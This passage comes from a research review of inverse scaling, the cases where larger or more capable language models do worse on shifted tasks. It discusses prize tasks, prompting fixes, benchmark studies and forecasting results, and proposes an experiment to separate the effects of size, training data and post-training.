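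Miceli-Barone and colleagues took 1,000 functions from public code and added a statement before each that swapped two built-in names. They compared the probability a model gave the original code, which was now wrong, with the probability it gave the same code with the names exchanged. This is another concept shift, and code that respects such a swap must be very rare in training data. But the task isn't purely artificial, since some popular libraries redefine built-in names.

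Every model preferred the wrong version on every function, so accuracy was zero at all sizes. But larger models had a higher loss, which rises as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

The loss rose with size in OpenAI's GPT-3 models and in the OPT family, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.94 between the logarithms of size and loss. The trend was mostly flat in CodeGen, which was trained on much more code. OpenAI's code models appeared to improve with size, but there were only two of them. These correlations are rough because most families had only four to six sizes, but they suggest that the effect depends on the training data as well as on size.

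Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed chat models both versions of a program and asked which was more likely to be correct. All four models tested chose the wrong program far more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Two Claude models from Anthropic scored between 10% and 18%, and the more capable one did better. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored below 4%, with some sign that the more capable one did worse.

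### How common such tasks are

None of this evidence comes from a random sample of tasks. The first-round announcement of the *Inverse Scaling Prize* describes the contest as a call for important tasks where larger models do worse. Entrants tested their ideas on GPT-3 and could drop those that didn't show this pattern. Of the 99 entries, 11 won, but that isn't the share that showed inverse scaling, because judges also considered importance and novelty, and some losing entries may have shown it too.

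Testing on unreleased models makes it unlikely that the trends are peculiar to GPT-3, but it doesn't make the tasks representative. Tasks also had to show inverse scaling on some of these models to win, so one would expect the winners to show it. First-round entrants also saw their results on these models before the second round and could revise their tasks.

Zhang and colleagues drew their 100 questions from a subset of NeQA where accuracy on the original questions clearly rose with model size, because this made the trend easier to study. Miceli-Barone and colleagues designed their task in the contest's format, and the contest's organisers donated part of the study's computing credits.

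A few well-measured cases, such as Resisting Correction, are enough to refute the claim that a lower training loss always brings better performance on other tasks, even if those cases were selected for showing a reversal. But because of that selection, the prize can't be used to estimate how often a user would meet one.

Ordinary benchmarks give a better idea of how often larger models do worse. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems on which smaller models beat larger ones, making up between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark. These shares may overstate how often larger models have a lasting disadvantage, since some small models will beat large ones on some problems by chance. Larger models can also do worse on a tenth of a benchmark's problems and still do better on the benchmark as a whole.

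*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that performance on downstream tasks closely followed a linear scaling law only 39% of the time. The other 61% can't all count as inverse scaling, because noisy trends and sudden improvements also fail to fit a line. Irregular scaling is therefore common on downstream tasks, but a steady decline in performance as models grow could still be rare.

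## The view that the reversals fade with scale or better prompting

The models in the Inverse Scaling Prize were large for 2022, but each took fewer than 6 × 10²³ operations to train. If scores fell with scale because the models could do only part of a task, a still larger model might manage the rest. On this view, inverse scaling ends once models are large enough, and a better prompt can end it at a smaller size.

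### The prize tasks on a larger model

For *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Jason Wei and three colleagues at Google ran all eleven prize tasks on the company's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters, using the contest's prompts and scoring. The largest PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, nearly five times as many as any model in the contest. The table gives accuracy on the ten multiple-choice tasks.

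| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Trend, by their count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 47% | 20% | 45% | 88% | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 41% | 38% | 27% | 60% | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100% | 0% | 58% | 76% | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 93% | 73% | 77% | 83% | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 55% | 34% | 31% | 40% | U-shaped |
| NeQA | 44% | 46% | 29% | 40% | U-shaped |
| Redefine | 72% | 65% | 57% | 44% | Inverse |
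| Into the Unknown | 50% | 50% | 36% | 37% | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22% | 40% | 45% | 91% | Improving |
| Average | 53% | 36% | 40% | 56% | |

They also counted Prompt Injection as inverse, which makes four inverse tasks, six U-shaped ones and one that improves.

The number of tasks that recover with scale depends on how one defines recovery. Loss on Prompt Injection rose from 0.3 to 2.2 and then fell to 1.7 at the largest size, so one could reasonably call that task U-shaped too. But the largest model beat the smallest on only three of the eleven tasks: Hindsight Neglect, Sig Figs and Repetitive Algebra. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a U-shaped curve doesn't mean a task is solved.

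GPT-4's results give this view some further support. McKenzie and colleagues note that accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4. GPT-4 also did well on Into the Unknown, where PaLM had not recovered, but poorly on Memo Trap. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as the earlier models, so something other than scale could explain the increase.

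### The distractor explanation

Wei and his co-authors extend the distractor explanation from NeQA and three similar tasks to all eleven, suggesting that each contains an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. In Hindsight Neglect, the distractor task is to tell whether the person won the bet, and the true task is to judge whether the odds were good. A small model can do neither, so it guesses, and the 1B model scores 47%. A medium-sized model can tell whether the person won but can't judge the odds, so it is usually wrong, and the 8B model scores 20%. The largest model can judge the odds and ignore the outcome.

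They call this account speculative and did not measure the two skills separately. Zhang and colleagues did so for negated questions, and explain the shape of each curve by the size at which models' answers begin to reflect the word "not". The curve falls throughout if every model in a family is below that size, rises throughout if every model is above it, and is U-shaped if that size falls within the family's range.

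The earlier formula for negated questions reproduces these curves. The numbers below are invented. Both prompts leave the model's knowledge unchanged, but the stronger one makes the model more likely to process the "not" correctly.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Notices "not", weak prompt | Score | Notices "not", strong prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 55% | 10% | 46% | 60% | 51% |
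| Medium | 75% | 10% | 30% | 80% | 65% |
| Large | 95% | 80% | 77% | 90% | 86% |

With the weak prompt, scores fall and then rise as models get larger, while with the strong prompt they rise steadily. Zhang and colleagues found that models begin to respond to "not" at smaller sizes with stronger prompts and in stronger model families.

The explanation fits some prize tasks better than others. Under this explanation, small models should start near chance, but the smallest PaLM scored 93% on Resisting Correction and 5% on Pattern Match Suppression. McKenzie and colleagues expected recovery to be harder to predict on tasks with a strong prior, where the prompt conflicts with familiar text, because further training could strengthen both the familiar pattern and the ability to follow the prompt. PaLM's results are consistent with that concern. The largest model scored about 90% on both tasks with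 misleading demonstrations but did worse than the smallest on all four tasks with a strong prior.

A U shape can also come from changes in how often training runs succeed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found this in small transformers trained to count, whose average accuracy fell and then rose with size. Wei and colleagues had only one PaLM model of each size, so their curves can't separate the effect of size from chance variation between training runs.

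### Examples and reasoning in the prompt

Wei and colleagues then changed the prompts. They added one solved example, either drawn at random from the task's dataset for each question or written by hand and kept the same throughout. In another version, the handwritten example also included the reasoning. Finally, they replaced the example with the sentence "Let's think step by step". The table shows the 540B model's accuracy on seven of the tasks.

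| Task | Plain prompt | Random example | Fixed example | Fixed example with reasoning | "Step by step" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 40% | 53% | 62% | 89% | 35% |
| Into the Unknown | 37% | 48% | 48% | 83% | 39% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 0% | 24% | 0% | 52% | 13% |
| Redefine | 44% | 69% | 65% | 71% | 17% |
| Resisting Correction | 83% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 19% |
| Sig Figs | 60% | 74% | 73% | 43% | 28% |
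| Repetitive Algebra | 91% | 90% | 79% | 65% | 68% |

When the prompt included a random example, the scaling curves for all four inverse-scaling tasks became U-shaped or flat. Prompting models to spell out their reasoning raised the score on NeQA from 40% to 89%, a much larger gain than increasing model size alone produced on that task. However, it lowered the scores on Sig Figs and Repetitive Algebra.

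Some of the upward trends with reasoning overstate the improvement because the scoring changed. With reasoning, the model had to write its answer in the right form instead of ranking two options, and small models often failed to do this. The 1B model's score on Resisting Correction fell from 96% with the fixed example to under 1% when the example included reasoning. Wei and colleagues say the rising curve on Redefine came from small models getting worse.

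The bigger difficulty is that a solved example works by showing that the tempting answer is wrong, so whoever writes it must already know about the failure. The prompt "Let's think step by step" doesn't require that knowledge, but it clearly helped on only two tasks, Pattern Match Suppression and Modus Tollens. On some of the others, the models often wrote no reasoning.

Adding more examples does not reliably fix the reversals either. McKenzie and colleagues tried up to 72 examples. This improved the trends on most tasks but lowered every tested model's accuracy on Sig Figs. On Resisting Correction, accuracy rose with the number of examples, then fell at the two largest numbers.

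Reasoning can itself go wrong when the prompt contains misleading material. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by length. When the prompt included misleading passages, the longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark tested. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports that reasoning helped only some models ignore stray instructions in a reference text.

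### Limits on answer length

Asking for less reasoning helps on some problems. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, published in April 2026, Hakim tested three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and four with 32 to 405 billion on the 115 benchmark problems where smaller models had beaten larger ones. The models answered with and without a length limit, which was 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension.

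The limit raised the large models' accuracy from 40% to 67% and lowered the small models' from 84% to 81%. The gap between them shrank from 44 points to 15. The effect differed between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Problems | Small models' lead, no limit | Small models' lead, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13 | 13 points | −8 points |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 11 | 27 points | −16 points |
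| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71 points | 19 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56 points | 22 points |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 34 | 24 points | 24 points |

The order reversed on only two benchmarks, which together contribute 24 of the 115 problems. Hakim suggests that the reasoning large models generate leads them to errors on easy problems, and that BoolQ did not benefit because its questions require combining several sentences.

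Selection probably accounts for part of the improvement. The problems were ones that large models had happened to get wrong under the standard prompt, so even a harmless rewording would probably have let them get some right. Selection should also have made the small models lose ground, but they lost only three points, so it is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. A test with a reworded prompt and no length limit would help show how much selection contributed. Hakim calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound for another reason: the four large models were chosen partly for their tendency to overexplain.

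### Pretraining and rare counterexamples

Earlier evidence for the optimistic view comes from a comparison of pretrained models with older ones. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained thirteen models on one kind of text and tested them on another, such as short expert film reviews and long amateur ones. On a task of judging how similar two sentences are, an LSTM, an older type of network, lost more than 35% of its performance after the shift, while the pretrained model RoBERTa improved slightly.

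This is evidence that pretraining improves robustness, but not that larger models are more robust. Larger versions of BERT and the related model ALBERT did not have a smaller gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar text. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text than BERT, was more robust. However, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, found that pretrained models were less robust than older ones when the data were noisy.

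In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Tu, Lalwani and colleagues looked for the source of the benefit. They fine-tuned models on MultiNLI and tested them on McCoy and colleagues' pairs, where shared words no longer signal entailment. They also fine-tuned models to recognise paraphrases and tested them on pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped.

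| Model | Entailment pairs with shared words | Paraphrase pairs with swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 50% | 41% |
| BERT-base | 63% | 36% |
| BERT-large | 71% | 40% |
| RoBERTa-base | 74% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-large | 77% | 40% |

Size and pretraining both helped on the entailment pairs but made little difference on the paraphrases.

The entailment gains came from a few counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. In 727 of MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but is not entailed by it. When Tu and colleagues removed enough of these pairs, most of the pretrained models fell to about the level of guessing. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop. The largest RoBERTa model held up slightly better than the rest, but it also got much worse.

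The paraphrase data contain only 247 such counterexamples, and their pattern is harder to learn. Models trained directly on the entailment pairs soon reached 100%, but those trained on nearly 12,000 swapped-word pairs struggled to reach 90%.

This helps explain when size is harmful. The large classifiers that Sagawa and colleagues studied memorised their exceptions one by one, which didn't help them with new cases. The pretrained models that Tu and colleagues studied learned something general from theirs, but they needed some exceptions to learn from. A larger model can't generalise from counterexamples that aren't in its training data.

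Training on the right text can improve performance more than adding parameters. According to *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), further pretraining on text rich in negation raised a one-billion-parameter Llama model from 38% to 45% on NeQA. The best three-billion-parameter model reached 73%, compared with 40% for PaLM 540B with a plain prompt.

### Spelling, arithmetic and negation

Newer studies make small changes to ordinary problems and compare models of different sizes. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) edited school mathematics problems, gave both versions to three Llama 3.1 models, and counted how often a model got one version right and the other wrong.

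| Edit | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Active sentence made passive | 11% | 2% | 6% |
| Casual style | 16% | 6% | 6% |
| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |
| Average of 13 edits | 10.8% | 4.2% | 5.5% |

Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters helped a lot with most edits but only slightly with negation. The 405B model did no better than the 70B model on average. Each edit had only about 100 problems, so differences of a few points between these two models could be due to chance.

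One likely reason for the difference is that a misspelling leaves the correct answer unchanged, while adding "not" often changes it. Strong expectations can help a model interpret a misspelled word, but they can also lead it to overlook a negation. They hurt performance on Resisting Correction, where the task is to preserve the misspelling.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested thirteen models on a similar set of problems but corrupted the reasoning instead of the question. They gave each model the start of a solution, either correct or altered, and asked it to finish. The last column below gives the slope of their fitted line, which is the increase in the share of its accuracy that a model keeps for each tenfold increase in size.

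| Alteration | Points lost, Ministral 3B | Points lost, Llama 3.1 8B | Points lost, Mistral Large (675B) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 58 | 35 | 8 | 0.194 |
| Changed units | 33 | 7 | 1 | 0.065 |
| Skipped steps | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0.031 |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | 7 | 17 | 1 | 0.026 |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.006 |

The slope for skipped steps is small because most small models already coped well with them, which left little room for improvement. By contrast, negation in Otmakhova and colleagues' test still changed the largest model's answers on 18% of the problems. The slopes are approximate, since several developers don't publish their models' sizes and Aravindan and Kejriwal had to use outside estimates.

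### Can anyone predict the turn?

Accuracy that recovers can fall again. While the largest Anthropic model in the prize study was training, its accuracy on Resisting Correction fell, rose and then fell again. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that nobody knew how to predict the scale at which a given task would recover.

Wu and Lo (2024) tried to make such predictions in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They sorted the questions in several multiple-choice benchmarks by difficulty and compared 56 models. As compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. These opposite trends roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy stayed flat until both groups began to improve.

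One of the hard MMLU questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² operations gave an average probability of 29% to the option that would be right without "doesn't", and 18% to the correct one. So the distractor pattern can occur in an ordinary exam. But some of the dip occurs because Wu and Lo defined the hardest questions as those on which the smaller models did worst.

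The forecast of the recovery used a quadratic curve for the hard questions and a fifth-degree polynomial for the easy ones, both fitted only to models below the point where accuracy starts to rise sharply. On three datasets, the average of the two curves, converted to accuracy, predicted the rise better than a standard S-shaped curve.

The test was easier than a real forecast. Wu and Lo identified the take-off point by eye, from results that included the larger models, and they chose the degrees of the polynomials to suit the shapes they expected. A quadratic fitted to a performance curve that is levelling off after a fall will turn upwards whether or not performance later improves.

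PaLM's scores show that results from smaller models can give little indication of whether a decline will reverse at larger scale. Across the three smaller models, accuracy fell from 41% to 38% to 27% on Sig Figs, and from 72% to 65% to 57% on Redefine. The 540B model scored 60% on Sig Figs but only 44% on Redefine. A quadratic in the logarithm of model size, drawn through the first three Sig Figs scores, would have predicted about 6% for the 540B model.

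## Do current models still get worse with size on shifted tasks?

Larger or more capable models still do worse than smaller ones in several tests from 2025 and 2026, as they did in some tests of models from 2023. These tests rarely show that size is the reason, because developers usually change the training text and the post-training (the training after next-token pretraining, such as teaching a model to follow instructions) along with the number of parameters. The clearest evidence that size itself does harm comes from only two sizes of Llama 3.1.

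### False rules in the prompt

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FakeContext-Bench, a set of 3,500 questions whose prompts present a false rule along with worked examples that follow it. In one prompt, a user offers a personal theory that force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, and three examples apply the formula. The question asks for the actual average net force on a 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The false rule gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons, but the correct answer is 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons.

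The main measure, the Reality Rate, is the share of correct answers among those that match either the truth or the false rule. The table shows results for Qwen3 base models. ICLEval is a separate test of how well a model learns valid rules from examples in the prompt.

| Qwen3 base model | ICLEval | Correct | False rule | Neither | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 44.9% | – | – | – | 27.6% |
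| 4B | 67.2% | 20.6% | 53.9% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 8B | 69.7% | 23.1% | 60.7% | 16.2% | 27.5% |
| 14B | 72.3% | 19.3% | 60.7% | 20.0% | 24.1% |

Li and colleagues describe an overall inverse-scaling trend because the ICLEval score rises by 27 points while the Reality Rate falls by 3.5. But among these four sizes, the entire drop occurs at 14 billion parameters. The 14B model gave fewer correct answers than the 8B model and more answers that matched neither the correct one nor the false rule's, but it did not give the false rule's answer more often.

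Post-training can't explain the drop, because base models haven't had any. Size might explain it, but there is only one model of each size, and the paper does not say whether all of them were trained on the same text. Whether 24 is a mistake for a base model is also debatable, because a base model is trained only to continue text, and after three examples that follow a formula, a fourth that follows it is a plausible continuation.

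This failure is the opposite of the one in Redefine, the prize task that gave π a new value. In Redefine, larger models tended to rely on what they had learned in training, even though the right answer came from the prompt. In this test, the right answer comes from training, and the examples in the prompt lead models away from it. When Li and colleagues removed the examples, the Reality Rate rose by 30 points on average. Simply giving the prompt more or less weight would improve a model's results on one of these tests and worsen them on the other.

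#### The effect of post-training

Post-training made much more difference than size. Li and colleagues trained the same base models further in several ways. One method, Symbol Tuning, replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model has to rely on the examples. Their own method, J-ICL, mixes cases where the demonstrated rule applies with cases where it doesn't.

| Reality Rate | Base | After Symbol Tuning | After J-ICL |
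|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.7% | 26.4% | 27.4% |
| 8B | 27.5% | 9.8% | 34.0% |
| 14B | 24.1% | 8.3% | 36.9% |

Across the same three models, performance falls steeply with size after Symbol Tuning but improves steadily with size after J-ICL. Larger models seem to learn more from either kind of training, so whether performance rises or falls with size depends on what that training rewards. Someone who tested only the symbol-tuned models could easily have attributed the decline to size.

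Among leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest Reality Rate, at 55%. Kimi K3 reached 45%, Qwen3.8-Max 42%, GLM-5.3 41%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 37% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. All six are still vulnerable, but five of them did better than every Qwen3 base model in the table, so there is no sign of a steady decline from small models to the most capable ones. The models differ in size, data and post-training, so their scores can't separate the effects of these three factors.

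### Forecasts of growth that may break

In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute tested about 30 models on series that grow faster and faster and may then collapse. In one test, models saw 60 days of rising, unlabeled case numbers from a simulated epidemic and forecast up to 210 days ahead. A public-health intervention later cut transmission, and cases fell. Assuming that growth will continue is therefore a shortcut, because it fits all the data in the prompt but fails once the intervention takes effect.

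For each forecast, a model gave five percentiles of the outcome, from the 10th to the 90th. Merrill and colleagues scored the whole distribution and compared each model's average score with its rank on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A negative correlation in the table means that more capable models forecast worse.

| Series | Rank correlation between capability and forecast quality |
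|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Linear growth followed by a drop | +0.61 |
| Strategy games, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Strategy games, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| US influenza surveillance | +0.14 |

The linear series suggest that a sudden drop isn't enough to cause the problem. Extending a straight line too far causes a limited error, but a series that doubles every ten days would grow two-million-fold in 210 days.

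Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth trends were known to have broken, so those results can't show how often models would fail in practice. The measles data are better for this, since they cover every usable season in each state from 1928 to 1962. But the measles correlation is less secure, because leaving out three Mistral models halves it at 16 weeks, from −0.40 to −0.20.

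#### Where the forecasts go wrong

Forecasts get worse mostly at the 90th percentile. For strategy-game quantities that could collapse, such as a civilisation's treasury or territory, the correlation for this percentile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the 10th percentile hardly changed. More capable models raised their 90th percentile estimates to follow the growth but left their 10th percentile estimates about where they were.

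The score for a 90th-percentile estimate q, when the outcome is y, is

$$\ell_{0.9}(q,y) = \begin{cases} 0.9\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ 0.1\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

Lower scores are better. The penalty per unit for overshooting is a ninth of the penalty for undershooting, but an estimate can overshoot by any amount.

There was some reason to raise the upper estimates. In the games, only 61% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th-percentile estimates, when 90% should have. More capable models came closer to 90%, but when the growth trend broke, their upper estimates could be enormously too high.

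Most earlier tests of language models as forecasters could not detect this, because each question covered only one threshold, such as whether cases will exceed 500. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The invented forecasts below give the same probability of more than 500 cases, and the actual number is 100.

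| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of more than 500 cases | 30% | 30% |
| 90th percentile | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Loss on the 90th percentile | 90 | 9,990 |

Merrill and colleagues' main measure, the continuous ranked probability score, avoids this by adding up the Brier score over every possible threshold z:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

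where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z. When they calculated both scores from the same game forecasts, capability had a correlation of +0.50 with quality on a single threshold and −0.51 on the full distribution. On measles, the more capable models did better at all nine thresholds tested, which ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. The cost must therefore come largely from thresholds above nearly anything that happened.

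So whether the more capable models are worse forecasters depends on how the forecast is used. They might well give a better estimate of the chance that cases will exceed a hospital's capacity, but they could badly mislead someone who orders supplies to cover the 90th percentile.

Telling the models what the data described helped only sometimes. Naming the country and start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, but a similar label made no difference for hyperinflation. Four models asked directly about the episodes identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the result. When forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise them but still followed the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times the eventual outcome.

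#### Separating size from post-training

Ranking models by capability doesn't isolate the effect of size, so Merrill and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 at 70 and 405 billion parameters, each before and after Meta's post-training. They gave all four models the same 100 simulated epidemics as plain numbers and had each one continue every series ten times, because base models don't reliably produce percentiles on request. The table shows the median error at 210 days, where lower is better.

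| Llama 3.1 | Base | Post-trained | Series on which post-training raised the error at least tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| 405B | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |

Among base models, the larger one had 3.6 times the median error of the smaller. After post-training, it had 100 times the error. On linear series without a drop, all four models had medians between 5 and 7. Size and post-training therefore each made the forecasts worse, and together they made them far worse than either did alone. This resembles the pattern after Symbol Tuning, where further training also harmed the larger models most.

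This is better evidence about the effect of size than the correlations, but it covers only two sizes from one model family, and Merrill and colleagues did not control what text Meta used for each. They also cannot tell which part of post-training is responsible, because Meta did not release the intermediate versions.

### Images and text

In *On the Limits of Scale* (October 2026), Saxena, Suglia and colleagues looked for inverse scaling in ordinary benchmarks for models that process both images and text. They tested 19 models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2), with 1 to 241 billion parameters, on 29,386 questions. Within each family, they compared every pair of models on every category with at least 20 questions, and counted a case of inverse scaling when the smaller model got at least five more questions right.

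Saxena and colleagues found 375 reversals in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead in about three quarters of the comparisons. Molmo 2 has only two sizes, and that pair produced 20 of the reversals. In the other three families, the smallest model beat the largest by five or more in 9 of 666 comparisons. Many of the reversals are therefore dips between neighbouring sizes that do not continue across the full range.

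Some dips are large. On jigsaw puzzles, the Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, while one with 30 billion scored 60%. The 30B model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only part of its network for each token, about 3 billion parameters. By that measure it is the smaller model. But this design can't explain every dip. The 4B model also beat an ordinary 32B model by 22 points on the same puzzles, and 193 of the 375 cases remained when Saxena and colleagues excluded mixtures of experts.

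When both models in each pair were asked to reason step by step, the smaller model's lead remained in 96 of the 375 cases, or 25.6%. The share was 42% on BLINK, the visual-perception benchmark that includes the jigsaws, and under 8% on the larger set of university-level questions. In another 101 cases, the larger model moved ahead. Better reasoning by the larger models accounts for at most part of the improvement, because the smaller model lost accuracy in 251 cases. Some of the original leads would also probably have shrunk on any second test, because Saxena and colleagues had selected cases in which the smaller model was ahead.

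These results provide little evidence about distribution shift, because the benchmarks were not designed to make a familiar cue point to the wrong answer. They also don't isolate the effect of size, because models sold under one name can differ in their training data, post-training and image-processing component. Saxena and colleagues say their results describe released products, not the effect of parameter count.

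### Longer reasoning

Scale can also mean how long a model reasons before answering. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied this reasoning time rather than model size. Each model's parameters stayed the same, so neither size nor training can explain a change in its accuracy.

In one test, models answered trivial counting questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, with irrelevant probabilities or computer code added to the prompt. On the version with probabilities, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning budget increased.

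Gema and colleagues also let models choose their own reasoning length, then ranked five answers to each question by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. This drop is harder to interpret because a model may write more after making a mistake, and R1 did not show the same pattern when the researchers set its reasoning budget. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on this test in both set-ups.

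The closest example of a shortcut comes from a test in which models used real student data to predict grades from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave study time less weight and relied more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Adding 8 or 16 solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

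The tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which larger models had done worse, showed little decline with longer reasoning. Model size and reasoning length therefore appear to cause different failures, and a decline with longer reasoning is not evidence that a larger model would do worse. In comparisons between models, however, a larger model that also reasons for longer could do worse because of either its size or its longer reasoning.

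### New results in mathematics

All of this evidence concerns failures, but the record of language models in mathematics in 2026 shows that they can handle some tasks far from their training text. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes frontier AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, dozens of which were solved within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

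OpenAI released 372 results in a single day in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of them solve the whole problem and another 27% solve special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, so most of the work was not a search for one object that disproves a conjecture.

An open problem has no published solution, so the models could not have copied these results from their training text, though they did use known methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses from mathematicians, Roman Sauer says that two of OpenAI's solutions, to very different problems, used a technique from a paper he had co-written. He called the solutions deeply creative. Applying a known method where nobody had thought to use it still goes beyond the training data, and much human mathematics works like this. The general claim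 that language models only reproduce what they have seen is therefore no longer tenable.

But a model could be excellent at solving open problems and still be poor at resisting shortcuts, because the two involve different kinds of distribution shift. A new theorem is an unusual input, but the standard for a valid proof is the same as in the training text, so this is a covariate shift. Most of the reversals involve a concept shift, in which a familiar cue or trend starts to point to the wrong answer.

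Mathematics also makes shortcuts easier to catch. A proof that rests on a misleading resemblance fails when someone checks it, and 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof that a computer can verify. A forecast or a quick answer to a user usually has no such check. The results also show what OpenAI's model can do at its best more than how reliable it is, since it attempted about 4,000 problems to get 372 results.

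The mathematical results also don't show what pretraining scale contributed. Leech and colleagues estimate that a result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. Long reasoning was therefore part of the method, and post-training may have been just as important. One model produced the October results, so they contain no comparison between sizes. Crediting pretraining scale would require knowing how a smaller model did with the same data, post-training and reasoning budget.

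### An experiment to separate the causes

The studies of failures also lack that comparison. Saxena and colleagues suggest training image-and-text models of several sizes with the same fully released recipe. A fuller experiment would also vary the data and the post-training, one at a time.

The experiment would start with base models of at least five sizes, trained on the same text in the same order. A second set would repeat this with text that includes more counterexamples to the cues being tested. Every base model would then go through the same two or three kinds of post-training, each applied separately. In both the Llama and Qwen3 results, the effect of post-training depended heavily on size, so an experiment that varied it at only one size would miss much of the effect.

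The researchers would have to choose the shifts and scoring rules before seeing any results. Otherwise they could keep only the tasks that show a reversal, as entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize could. Each shifted test would need a matched version in which the cue still works, to show whether larger models had learned the cue. Models would get the same reasoning budget, and several training runs per size would show how much scores vary by chance. For forecasts, the scores should cover the whole distribution.

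| Result on the shifted tests | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Base models get worse with size, even on the text with more counterexamples | Size |
| Base models get worse with size only on the text with few counterexamples | Size combined with gaps in the data |
| Base models hold steady or improve, but their post-trained versions get worse with size | Post-training, made worse by size |
| Nothing gets worse with size | The earlier reversals came from other differences between models, or from the choice of tasks |

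Cost is the main obstacle. The Reality Rate fell only at 14 billion parameters, and the forecasting comparison used models of 70 and 405 billion. Few groups outside the largest developers could afford to train a full set of models at those sizes.

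## Can a law fitted on small models forecast performance after a shift?

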